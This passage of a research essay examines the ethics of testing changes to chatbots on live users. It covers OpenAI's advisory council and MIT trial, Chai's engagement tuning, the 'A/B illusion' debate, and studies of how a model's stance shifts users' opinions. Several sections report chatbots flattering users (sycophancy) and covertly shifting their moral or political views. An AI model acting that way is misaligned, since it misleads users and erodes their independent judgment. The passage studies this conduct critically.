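Before the council formally existed, some of its experts helped OpenAI decide which parental controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents whose teenager might be in distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announces a "trusted contact" feature and credits work with the council and a network of physicians. The feature, which OpenAI began rolling out in May 2026, lets an adult name someone for the company to alert if its automated systems and trained reviewers find signs that the user is at serious risk of self-harm.

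The council's advice had less effect when it conflicted with a planned product. In January 2026, OpenAI briefed the members on an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. They unanimously objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get around the age checks. OpenAI kept working on the feature, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. It postponed the launch in March, but said it did so because other work had a higher priority. If an IRB had unanimously objected to a study it covered, the study could not have gone ahead.

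### The study with MIT

OpenAI has also run an experiment on model behavior with the safeguards a university would expect. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The trial tested whether the way a chatbot talks and what people talk to it about affect their loneliness and their dependence on it.

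The participants were adults in the United States, recruited through an online research platform and paid $100 for finishing. Each had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team randomly assigned them to one of three versions:

- ordinary ChatGPT, in text only;
- a voice version with a neutral, professional manner;
- a voice version with a more expressive and emotionally engaging manner.

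It also randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of conversation: personal, non-personal, or on any topic they liked. This gave nine groups. The two voice versions differed only in their system prompts.

A commercial ethics board, WCG IRB, approved the study. Participants gave explicit informed consent, including for the use of their conversations. The consent form and every survey listed sources of mental health support, and the team watched for extreme use but saw none. OpenAI removed identifying details before passing the conversations to MIT. The researchers publicly registered their questions and hypotheses, which makes it harder to drop a disappointing result.

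Participants spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. At the same level of use, people with either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people with text. On a five-point scale of emotional dependence, they scored 0.11 points lower with the engaging voice and 0.07 points lower with the neutral one. These advantages shrank among heavier users. The differences were small, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries slightly oversimplify the result when they summarize it as voice making no difference.

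The result that got the most attention was that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end, socialized less and were more dependent on it, even after the researchers accounted for each person's starting point. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required minimum, so heavy use could have made them lonelier, or people who were getting lonelier could have talked more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one at all was good or bad for people.

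The team enrolled 2,539 people but included only 981 in the final analysis, partly because it excluded people who skipped too many daily tasks or surveys. Anyone who left because the chatbot upset them would be missing from the results.

A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used software to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. An A/B test that reports only averages could miss harm to this group, as Facebook's emotion experiment could have.

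### Two routes in one company

OpenAI was therefore using two very different procedures to study how people respond to changes in ChatGPT.

| | A/B test of HH | Trial with MIT |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Some of ChatGPT's ordinary users | Recruited and paid adults |
| Consent | None described | Explicit and informed |
| Outside ethics review | None described | WCG IRB |
| Main measures | Preferences and daily return | Loneliness, socializing, dependence and problematic use |
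| Support for participants | None described | Mental health resources and monitoring for extreme use |
| Publication | A short summary after the failure | A detailed paper |

The difference in safeguards does not match the difference in risk. The trial asked for a few minutes of conversation a day, often on a set topic such as what the participant was grateful for, while the users who got HH brought their own problems to it. The two differed mainly in purpose, since the trial was academic research that the team meant to publish and the A/B test was a step toward a release.

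The trial had drawbacks that a company would not want to accept for every update. It took a month, and restricting people to one kind of conversation made their use less natural. With 981 people, it was much too small to detect rare harms. An A/B test is better on all these points, but only if the company measures the right things.

The trial also had little immediate effect on the product. Fang and colleagues published their findings in March 2025, a month before HH. The study had prompted the idea of nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the safety researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team to adopt it, and that some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. IRB approval protected the trial's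 participants but did not oblige OpenAI to act on the findings.

### Live tests at other companies

Koko, an online peer-support service, tried AI on people in distress. In January 2023, its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that it had used GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to help support about 4,000 people. The model drafted messages, which the people offering support could edit before sending. Recipients rated these messages higher than ones people had written alone, but Koko soon withdrew the feature because, Morris wrote, the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write them.

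Critics accused Koko of experimenting on vulnerable people without their consent. Morris replied that the feature was opt-in and that everyone knew about it while it was live. His reply is hard to reconcile with his first description, in which people seemed to find out afterward.

Companion apps have a more direct commercial interest in long conversations. Chai Research, which runs one, published experiments in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023). The company trained a scoring model on signs of engagement in users' conversations and used it to reject draft replies that seemed less engaging. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and increased retention by more than 30%. Chai presented these increases as the goal. Fang and colleagues' results suggest that a company running such a test should also check how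 its heaviest users are doing.

### The example test under each route

If the company in the example test followed OpenAI's process of spring 2025, it would probably reject the version that disputes people's moral opinions. The woman who wants help with a message to her father might give a thumbs-down to a chatbot that tells her she is wrong, and she might not come back the next day. The current, more agreeable version would get better ratings and more return visits, so the company would conclude that it was better, even though it had run the test because it suspected that this version agreed too readily.

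The survey of moral views would help only if the company had decided beforehand what would count as a good result. Users' opinions could shift because the new version had helped them think or because it had worn them down. The company could not tell which from ratings and return visits, and neither measure would reflect what happened to the father.

In a trial like the one with MIT, the woman would know she was in a study and could leave. The researchers could ask her a month later whether she regretted her decision. But they would have to recruit her first, and she might not bring up her father in a conversation she knew they would read.

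## Is testing a change on some users worse than giving it to everyone?

OpenAI tested HH on a small share of its users before releasing it to hundreds of millions. An ethics board that followed academic rules would have taken an interest in the test and probably ignored the release, since a release without a comparison group hardly looks like research. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer thinks people make the same mistake when they object to a company's experiment but accept an untested release. She named it the "A/B illusion" in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (Meyer, 2015).

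### The A/B illusion

Meyer's usual example, from a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy* (Selinger, Polonetsky and Tene, 2018), is a chief executive who worries that some employees save too little for retirement. The company already sends everyone a letter about its pension contributions. The executive has a hunch that people would save more if the letter also told them what colleagues their age were saving. Nobody would expect her to ask permission to add this to every letter. But if savings then rose, she wouldn't know whether the new letter was the reason. To find out, she would have to send each version to a random half of the staff, and people would call that experimenting on employees.

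The argument goes like this:

1. The company may give everyone version A, or give everyone version B, on a hunch and without consent.
2. People who receive an untested version cannot consent to its effects anyway, because nobody knows what the effects are.
3. In a random comparison, each person gets A or B, so nobody gets anything that the company could not have given them already.
4. The comparison shows which version is better. If the company runs it before a release, fewer people get the worse version.
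5. It is therefore a mistake to treat the comparison as more suspect than the untested release.

Meyer limits the argument to low-risk tests of a company's own practices. The people in the test must be among those who stand to benefit from the result, and asking for their consent must be impossible without spoiling the test. Grimmelmann worried that readers would take her view as an excuse to skip ethics review. She responded in a blog post, *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, that she favors both review beforehand and debriefing afterwards. She objects to judging the test of a change more harshly than its release to everyone.

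Pearson Education randomly assigned schools to versions of its teaching software, some of which displayed encouraging messages as students worked. Critics condemned the test, although nobody seems to have objected to the older software, which offered no encouragement. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports that students who saw no messages attempted more problems than those who did. If Pearson had trusted its instincts and added the messages for everyone, it would probably have made the product worse without noticing.

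Tom Beauchamp, the philosopher who drafted the Belmont Report, has come to a similar view about medicine. In a 2010 speech that Meyer describes, he argued that the distinction between research and ordinary practice leads regulators to overprotect research subjects and underprotect patients.

### Do people really object to the comparison?

Meyer and colleagues tested whether the illusion exists in 16 studies with 5,873 people, most of them paid online participants in the United States. Each participant read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist that prevents deadly infections. One group read that he would print it on every doctor's badge, another that he would hang a poster of it in every treatment room, and a third that he would randomly assign patients to one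 or the other. The average rating was 3.93 for the badge, 4.35 for the poster and 2.74 for the experiment.

The researchers found the same pattern in six of seven other areas, while the basic income scenario showed no clear effect. For retirement plans, 37% objected to the experiment and 19% to each policy. Healthcare staff reacted much as the public did.

Meyer and colleagues also asked people to explain their ratings, and analyzed the answers in four of the studies. Of those who read about an experiment, 18% complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy made that complaint, although the policy descriptions didn't mention consent either.

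In *Experimentation Aversion* (2019), Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn suggested that the main result might be a statistical artifact. They imagined an experiment that gives people a dessert containing either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, each dessert is objectionable to 30% but the experiment is objectionable to 60%, even though nobody dislikes experiments. They argued that a fair test compares each person's rating of the experiment with that person's rating of whichever policy they like less.

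Each of the original participants had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate how people would rate the policy they liked less by pairing up ratings from different people. They did this for seven of the nine scenarios, and the aversion to experiments disappeared, with experiments averaging 3.48 and the less-liked policies 3.44. They left out the checklist scenario and one about blood pressure drugs, where they saw a different problem. In the checklist scenario, for example, only participants who rated the experiment learned that the hospital director had two safety measures available and was withholding one from some patients.

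In six earlier studies about companies, the same three researchers found that people accepted an experiment if they accepted every policy in it, even when the experiment involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2020, *Critical Condition*). When people found one of the policies unacceptable, they also objected to the experiment, but less strongly than to the policy itself.

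Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) made the fairer comparison directly in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, asking 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment, and to rank the three.

| Scenario | Rating of the less-liked policy | Rating of the experiment | Ranked the experiment best | Ranked it worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% | 46% |
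| Blood pressure drugs | 3.86 | 3.47 | 59% | 37% |
| Consumer genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 34% | 49% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 42% | 31% |

In four of the five scenarios, people on average rated an experiment comparing two policies lower than giving everyone the policy they liked less, so dislike of one policy can't explain the experiment's lower rating. But opinion was split. In the drug scenario, most people ranked the experiment best even though its average rating was the lowest.

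Later work has mostly confirmed that the aversion exists and that it varies. In *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 laypeople during the Covid-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% rated the experiment below the option they liked less, and 6% to 35% rated it above the option they liked more. Respondents showed little aversion to trials of Covid drugs and vaccines, possibly because nobody could assume that experts already knew what worked against a new disease.

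Mažar and two colleagues repeated one of the original studies, ran six variations on it, and reached a more skeptical conclusion in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (2023). Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (2023) that the exact repetition had reproduced the aversion. They added that the variations had changed many things at once, for example by asking participants to rate several hospitals on six measures, so it was unclear which change had mattered.

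None of these studies was about a chatbot. The scenarios in *Critical Condition* are probably the closest, since they involve companies, and they gave the least support to the idea that people dislike experiments as such. This suggests that much of the anger about an AI company's test will depend on what the tested versions do to people.

Even if many people inconsistently object to tests but not to untested releases, they could become consistent by objecting to both rather than to neither. Meyer and colleagues point out that someone who demands consent for the experiment should, to be consistent, demand it for the policies too.

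### The option of releasing neither

Meyer compares a test with an untested release, but a company can also leave its product as it is. If a company with 1.2 billion users tests a new version on 1% of them, it exposes 12 million people to any risk the new version carries. That is almost 1.19 billion fewer people than if it had released the new version to everyone, but 12 million more than if it had kept the current one.

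Meyer accepts that there is a third option and gives two reasons for choosing it. The first is that some practices are wrong whatever their effects. If Facebook adjusted its news feed to swing an election, the right response would be to stop it, not measure how well it worked. The second is that some changes are risky enough that a company should have to test them in small groups before any wider release, as drug companies do. She cites thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, as an example of the harm such trials can prevent.

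She also warns that early trials do not remove the need for later ones. Somebody still has to try the change first, and a small, short trial can miss harms that are rare or slow to appear. Volunteers in a controlled study may also behave differently from ordinary users.

Keeping the current version also has risks. If a company suspects its current model is harming people but declines to test a fix because experiments look bad, all of its users remain exposed to the suspected harm. Meyer defends Facebook's emotion experiment on these grounds.

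### When one version is probably worse

Medical researchers traditionally need "equipoise" before they assign patients to treatments at random, meaning that the relevant experts as a group are uncertain which treatment is better. Meyer uses this idea in her chapter in Selinger and colleagues' handbook, but notes that ethicists dispute it. She writes that randomly giving people different versions is usually unfair only if there is good evidence beforehand that one of them is worse.

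It is hard to say who the relevant experts on a chatbot's manner would be. A company can be uncertain about a version overall and still have good reason to think it worse in one important respect, as OpenAI did with HH. A version can also be better for most people and dangerous for a few. Meyer raises a similar problem with IRBs, which must assign each study a single balance of risks and benefits even though the balance differs from subject to subject.

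OkCupid's experiment with false compatibility reports is a borderline case. Meyer defends it because the company did not know whether its algorithm predicted compatibility. OkCupid therefore told users nothing it knew to be false about their compatibility, although it did misreport the algorithm's prediction. In the experiment, telling a pair they were a good match predicted the number of messages they exchanged slightly better than the algorithm did.

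If a company has strong evidence that a version is harmful, it should neither test it on some users nor release it to everyone, so this objection gives no reason to prefer the release.

### What the company learns

Meyer's fourth step requires the comparison to produce knowledge useful to the people in it. A casino experiment in her chapter did not meet this requirement. Gary Loveman, who ran Caesars Entertainment, wanted to know whether gamblers would notice if slot machines kept 7% of the money put into them instead of 5%. He calculated that a player would need about 40 hours to be confident of the difference. He put both kinds on the casino floor, and customers used them equally often. The company then set all its machines to 7%, a change that brought in more than $300 million over the next decade.

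This was a well-designed experiment, and the company learned from it that customers wouldn't notice losing more money. Meyer's point is that some experiments serve customers much less well than others; she does not claim that 7% is an unethical rate. The legal scholar Ryan Calo had objected to her op-ed on similar grounds, saying that firms sometimes experiment to extract money from people.

Chatbot companies usually measure something between profit and welfare, such as how often users return. Meyer considers time spent on Facebook a reasonably good but imperfect proxy for how much people enjoy it. But she distinguishes what people want in the moment from what they want to want. Someone may choose a second slice of cake while wishing they cared more about their health, and a company can learn when that person is most likely to give in. A lonely user who talks to a chatbot until three in the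 morning may be in the same position.

A test that measures only engagement can do more damage than no test, because good results give managers a reason to overrule staff who have doubts, as happened with HH.

A test's length also limits what it can show. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* notes that medical trials often need much longer follow-up than technology companies' tests. A two-week test can show whether people like a more affectionate chatbot, but probably not whether they see less of their friends a year later.

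The company must also do something with the result. Meyer says a responsible company will respond appropriately to what it finds. If it keeps a practice despite important findings, it may have a duty to publish them so that users can decide for themselves. Users in a test get little benefit from findings that the company neither uses nor publishes.

Limiting a test to fewer people is also less reassuring when a company runs tests constantly. In 2013, Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was running about 200 experiments a day, each on several million users. A typical user was in about 15 of them at once, and hardly anyone was in none.

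### Whether the release needs review as well

Meyer's argument begins with the claim that a company may release either version to everyone. That is roughly true of the law in most places, but whether companies should have this freedom is a separate question. Linnet Taylor, who regards generative AI as an experiment on society, would deny that they should. If a release is an experiment, then a company that skips the A/B test is still experimenting, only without a control group. Meyer says almost the same about the chief executive in her example, who is "experimenting" on her employees whichever letter she sends. But Meyer wants people to be less alarmed by A/B tests, whereas Taylor wants authorities to pay more attention to uncontrolled releases.

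Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, supports Taylor's side with a wider set of cases, including self-driving cars on public roads and predictive policing in Dutch cities. He considers four possible justifications for holding similar experiments to different rules:

- **Risk.** Unregulated experiments might be safer, but an experimental Uber car killed a pedestrian.
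- **Setting.** Both regulated and unregulated researchers work in streets, homes and online services, so the setting doesn't separate them.
- **Purpose.** Universities sometimes do research for commercial ends, and companies sometimes do it out of curiosity or to solve social problems.
- **Professional role.** Academic scientists may owe the public more because they accept public money or need public trust. Mollen doubts this, since companies also rely on public trust and public infrastructure, but he admits that his answer is not conclusive.

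Mollen concludes that the rules should be the same for both groups. His argument is persuasive about the example of a university and a company running identical tests on chatbot users, but it does less to show what the common standard should be. He acknowledges that relaxing the rules for universities would also make them equal. He prefers to tighten them for everyone else, but leaves the full case for that to others. He also concedes that there is little empirical evidence that ethics rules reduce harm.

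Mollen criticizes the distinction between a university's experiments and a company's, and Meyer criticizes the distinction between a company's experiments and its ordinary releases. Anyone who finds both distinctions arbitrary has to decide whether to review releases too or to stop reviewing much academic research.

Reviewing every release would be impractical if a full committee had to consider each change to a button. Meyer says that the world would come to a standstill if every decision had to wait for a randomized trial. But she adds that tests of digital products tend to be quick and cheap, so the makers of these products have a stronger duty to find out what a change does before they release it. A rule based on the risk of the change could apply equally to tests and releases. A board could then approve a small test of a risky model and require the results before the company released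 the model to everyone.

### A worked example

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. With 1.2 billion weekly users, that is about 840,000 people. Suppose that a new version raises the rate by a fifth, to 0.084%. How large would an A/B test have to be to detect this increase?

The company has to choose how often it is willing to be wrong. By convention, it might accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions do not differ (5% two-sided significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real (80% power). The number of people needed in each arm is then approximately

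n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.0007, p₂ is 0.00084, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for 5% significance and 80% power. The answer is about 616,000 people per arm. In one week, the company would expect 431 of the people with the current version to show signs of psychosis or mania, and 517 of those with the new one. The difference is 86. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 60, so the company would probably notice.

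| People given the new version | Extra cases in a week | Chance of detecting the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.4 | About 5% |
| 100,000 | 14 | About 20% |
| 616,000 | 86 | 80% |
| 12 million | 1,680 | Nearly 100% |
| 1.2 billion (released to everyone) | 168,000 | No comparison group |

The first four rows assume a comparison arm of the same size. The test with 616,000 people per arm would cause about 86 extra cases, and an untested release would cause about 168,000, nearly 2,000 times as many. This is the best case for Meyer's argument, because the company would learn about a serious harm while it had affected few people.

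With 10,000 people per arm, the size of the groups in Chai's engagement tests, the company would expect 7 cases in one arm and 8.4 in the other. Nobody could tell that difference from chance. To be significant, the gap would have to be about 8 cases, more than five times the true difference, so a significant result from such a small test would be badly wrong about the size of the effect. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2025) calls this the winner's curse. It examines a published claim that rounding the corners of buttons increased clicks by 55%, and its much larger tests suggested little or no effect. A small test that finds no increase in psychosis is therefore very little evidence of safety, though it may be large enough to show that users like the new version.

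The calculation also assumes that the company can count cases accurately. If its software caught every real case but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 other users, false alarms would outnumber real cases, and the company would need about 1.4 million people per arm. Users might also confide more in the new version if it is warmer, and signs of mania would then appear in more conversations even if no more people were ill.

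OpenAI's 0.07% is an estimate of how many users show possible signs, not a count of diagnoses, and we can't tell from it how many of these people would have been unwell without a chatbot. The increase of a fifth is invented, and no published evidence shows that any real update had that effect. We also can't use the arithmetic to decide whether a company may expose 86 people to serious harm without asking them. It shows only that the harm from a release could be far greater than the harm from a test, and that a test can prevent the greater harm only if the company looks for it, uses enough people and is prepared to cancel the release.

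### The example test, compared with a release

The company in the example test suspects that its current model agrees too readily with users about ethics, so it has a reason to change something. If its only alternative were to give everyone the more argumentative version at once, the test would clearly be better. The woman with the ill father might have the same conversation in either case, but after a test the company could still decide not to release the new version to everyone.

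But the company has other options. It could try the new version on recruited volunteers first, or keep the current one while it looks for signs of harm in existing conversations. Unlike these options, the live test exposes her and her father to a risk they would not otherwise face, and the company would need a better justification than its freedom to release the version anyway.

The company's choice of 12 million people is also hard to defend. If the new version raised the rate of psychosis or mania by a fifth, an arm of that size would have 1,680 extra cases in the first week, about 20 times as many as the company needed to detect the problem. It could start with 616,000 people and expand only if the results were reassuring. But under its current plan, the company would miss the increase at either size, because it measures ratings, return visits and moral views, none of which would show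 that a user had become ill.

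## What changes when the experiment varies an AI's values?

Meyer's argument against the A/B illusion assumes that a comparison will show which version is better. A comparison of pension letters usually does, because the company and its employees mostly want the same thing from the letter. Two versions of a chatbot with different values are harder to rank, because people could agree on the results and still disagree about which version millions of users should have.

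### How far a model's stance moves its users

A model that favors one side of a question tends to shift its users' views toward that side. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that argued for one answer, which changed both what they wrote and the views they reported in a later survey. A study of 2,582 people in *Science Advances* in March 2026 found a similar effect from autocomplete suggestions, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* puts the shift at nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Most participants were unaware of it.

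In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans each played a mayor dividing leftover money among four services. Each participant then discussed the plan with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without knowing that the versions differed. On average, Republicans who got the liberal version cut public safety's share of the budget by 6.6 percentage points and raised education's by 5.0. Democrats who got the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 points and raised veterans' by 5.5. Participants who recognized the slant changed their budgets about as much as those who did not.

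The closest published match to the example test is a study of advice, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to treat the person's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable in one arm, and as unreasonable and morally unacceptable in the other. People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than people who talked to the other version, a difference of 25%. They were also 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the conflict. Yet they rated the model's answers 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

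*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how strongly a model tried to befriend its users. A steering vector is a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity, at a chosen strength, to push its behavior in one direction. The team used one to make five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, from cold and formal to very warm, and enrolled 2,028 British adults to talk to one of them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

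In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. But the warm versions left people about 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. They had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who get a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person will come to want the model more while liking it less.

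These are mostly modest average effects from short encounters, but they come from the same adjustments that companies make. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) summarizes a large experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues in which a model's persuasiveness depended more on its post-training and prompts than on its size or on tailoring arguments to the user.

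Ethics boards looked at all three chatbot studies. A University of Washington IRB judged Fisher and colleagues' study exempt. The researchers told participants about the slant afterward and let them withdraw, but nobody did. Stanford's IRB approved Cheng and colleagues' experiments, which also ended with a debriefing. Kirk and colleagues had approval from an Oxford committee and the UK AI Security Institute, and gave participants a button for reporting harm. So a test of a model's values can pass ethics review, at least when researchers recruit volunteers.

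### When a familiar model changes

Unlike those volunteers, users of a live product often have a history with the model, and some of them grieve when it changes.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues. They analyzed 54,861 posts in Reddit communities about ChatGPT and the companion app Replika, from the 30 days before and after a major update to each. In February 2023, Replika abruptly stopped erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than GPT-4o. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% for Replika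 and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

Neither company assigned the update at random, so something else could have upset people in the same weeks. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on Replika alone, checked for this by looking at the same weeks a year before and at another Replika update in June 2023. Negative posts did not rise in the same way in either case, so the February change is the likely cause.

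The size of the reaction is less certain. The researchers counted words and did not diagnose anyone, and people who post about a chatbot on Reddit are probably more attached to it than most users are. Unhappy users also post more. The Replika communities had 3,072 posts in the weeks before the update and 9,721 in the weeks after, so the share of negative posts may well overstate the share of unhappy users.

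*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts from the protest against GPT-4o's replacement. The Decoder reports that 27% of them showed emotional attachment. Having no choice about the switch did not deepen that attachment, but it turned frustration into demands for rights and fair treatment. Random assignment in an experiment also gives users no choice about which model they get.

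### Disagreement about which version did better

OpenAI's own scores showed that GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o, which the company counted as an improvement. Many of the users in De Freitas's data experienced the update as a loss. The company and these users disagree about how much comfort a chatbot should give. Neither has made a measurement error, and more data might not change anyone's mind.

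A company can check its users' ratings against the correct answer when a question has one. Georgetown Law's brief cites a 2023 Anthropic study that used 266 common misconceptions and found that models trained to predict human preferences often scored a well-written answer confirming the misconception higher than an accurate one. A company can't check ratings this way when users ask what a daughter owes her father, because that question has no answer key.

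Even a careful academic study has this problem. Cheng and colleagues treat willingness to repair a conflict as "prosocial" and count a drop in it as a harm. They had some outside support for this in a separate experiment with written scenarios, because they chose cases in which Reddit users had judged the person to be at fault. In the live experiment, people brought their own conflicts and nobody heard from the other side. Some of these people may have been right, and a model that persuaded a mistreated woman to apologize to her partner would score well on this measure.

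The critical model in that experiment also had instructions to find fault whatever the person described, so neither arm had a model that judged each case on its merits. The experiment is good evidence that a model's stance affects how people see their conflicts, but much weaker evidence about which stance a company should choose. Cheng and colleagues say they are not trying to define ideal model behavior.

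A reviewer who accepts "willingness to apologize" or "user satisfaction" as the outcome measure takes a position on a moral question, which approving a test of button colors doesn't require.

### A changed opinion does not feel like an injury

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested moral opinions directly, with approval from the University of Hong Kong's ethics committee. Their 53 participants rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, using a nine-point scale. After some of the ratings, a chatbot spent five minutes trying to change the participant's mind. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for severity if it was below.

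When the chatbot argued for severity, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then 6.8. Ratings barely changed when the chatbot talked about something else, such as cats and dogs.

The study is small, and the chatbot always pushed people toward the middle of the scale. High and low ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer a second time. The comparison ratings would not show this drift because they mixed high and low scores, whose changes would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that ruled this explanation out, but randomizing the direction of the argument would have been more convincing. Participants found both chatbots equally likable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that they did not notice the persuasion, but people can notice an attempt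 to persuade them and still like the persuader.

If the result holds up, it makes live tests harder to monitor. A company usually learns about harm from complaints, bad ratings and users who leave. A person whose moral opinion has shifted has no reason to complain, since she thinks her new opinion is correct. Cheng and colleagues found that participants called the agreeable model objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Asking users whether a model has misled them will therefore miss much of its influence. Their answers also won't distinguish people the model misled from those who learned something from a good argument.

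### Effects on other people, and after the test

Every conflict in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment involved someone who was not in the study. The agreeable model was less likely to mention that person or their point of view, which may be why its users were less willing to make amends. Strangers can be affected too. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how readers perceive people who write with AI, and those readers may never have used the tool themselves. Taylor argues in Issues in Science and Technology that we can no longer assume an experiment affects only one visible group of people.

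An A/B test is badly suited to finding such effects. Suppose a user in the example test changes her mind about family duty and then argues the point with her friends. The company has put 1% of its users in each arm, so about 98% of friends who use the chatbot will be in neither arm. The company will not survey them or compare them with anyone.

A company can end a test of a button by restoring the old button, but restoring the old software does not reverse a change in people's opinions. Teng and colleagues still found the shift after two weeks, and some of the persuasion in Hackenburg's experiment lasted for weeks.

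Attachment creates a different problem, because removing the model can hurt users. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, sadness about the conversations ending rose most in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. At the end, 44% spent extra time saying goodbye to the model. Participants knew the schedule from the start and received advice afterward, but users in an ordinary A/B test can't expect either.

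Reversing a change may not fully repair the damage either. In March 2023, Replika gave its longer-standing users the option of restoring their old companion. De Freitas and colleagues found that such an offer reduced mourning but did not remove it. A change that protects people can also cause distress. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes users who called Character.AI's ban on minors "absolute hell", although it considers the ban necessary. It adds that no major companion platform has designed a way for these relationships to end.

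A reviewer would therefore need to examine how a test begins and ends, as well as what happens during it. The philosopher Lange argues in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* that part of the moral problem lies in the provider's control over the AI companion. A company outside the relationship can rewrite one of the parties, and the user has no say.

### What the Common Rule tells a board to leave out

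Section 46.111(a)(2) of the Common Rule is the provision that tells an IRB to disregard the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings.

A board can still consider lasting effects on the subjects. If eight weeks with an argumentative chatbot changes a woman's view of her family for years, that change comes from taking part. The board does not consider what the company does with its findings, such as giving the winning version to everyone or using what it has learned about persuasion to sell subscriptions. It also does not consider effects on the woman's father, but that is because he is not a subject.

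The provision is also lopsided, because the board can count the importance of the knowledge in a study's favor but cannot count harmful uses of that knowledge against it. A company could argue that learning what changes people's moral opinions would be valuable, and the board could not treat possible misuse of the findings as a risk.

There are good reasons for the provision. Without it, a board could block a study of policing or immigration because its members feared the results. University researchers also usually publish their findings and let others decide, after some public debate, whether to act on them.

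In a product test, the company runs the experiment so that it can apply the result, perhaps within weeks. A board might argue that the effects of a release planned for next month are not "long-range," but most of the people who will receive it are still not research subjects. A standard IRB would therefore miss much of what matters about a change in a model's values. Stanford has tried a separate review of how research affects society, which a later section covers.

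### Can a shift in moral opinion be minimal risk?

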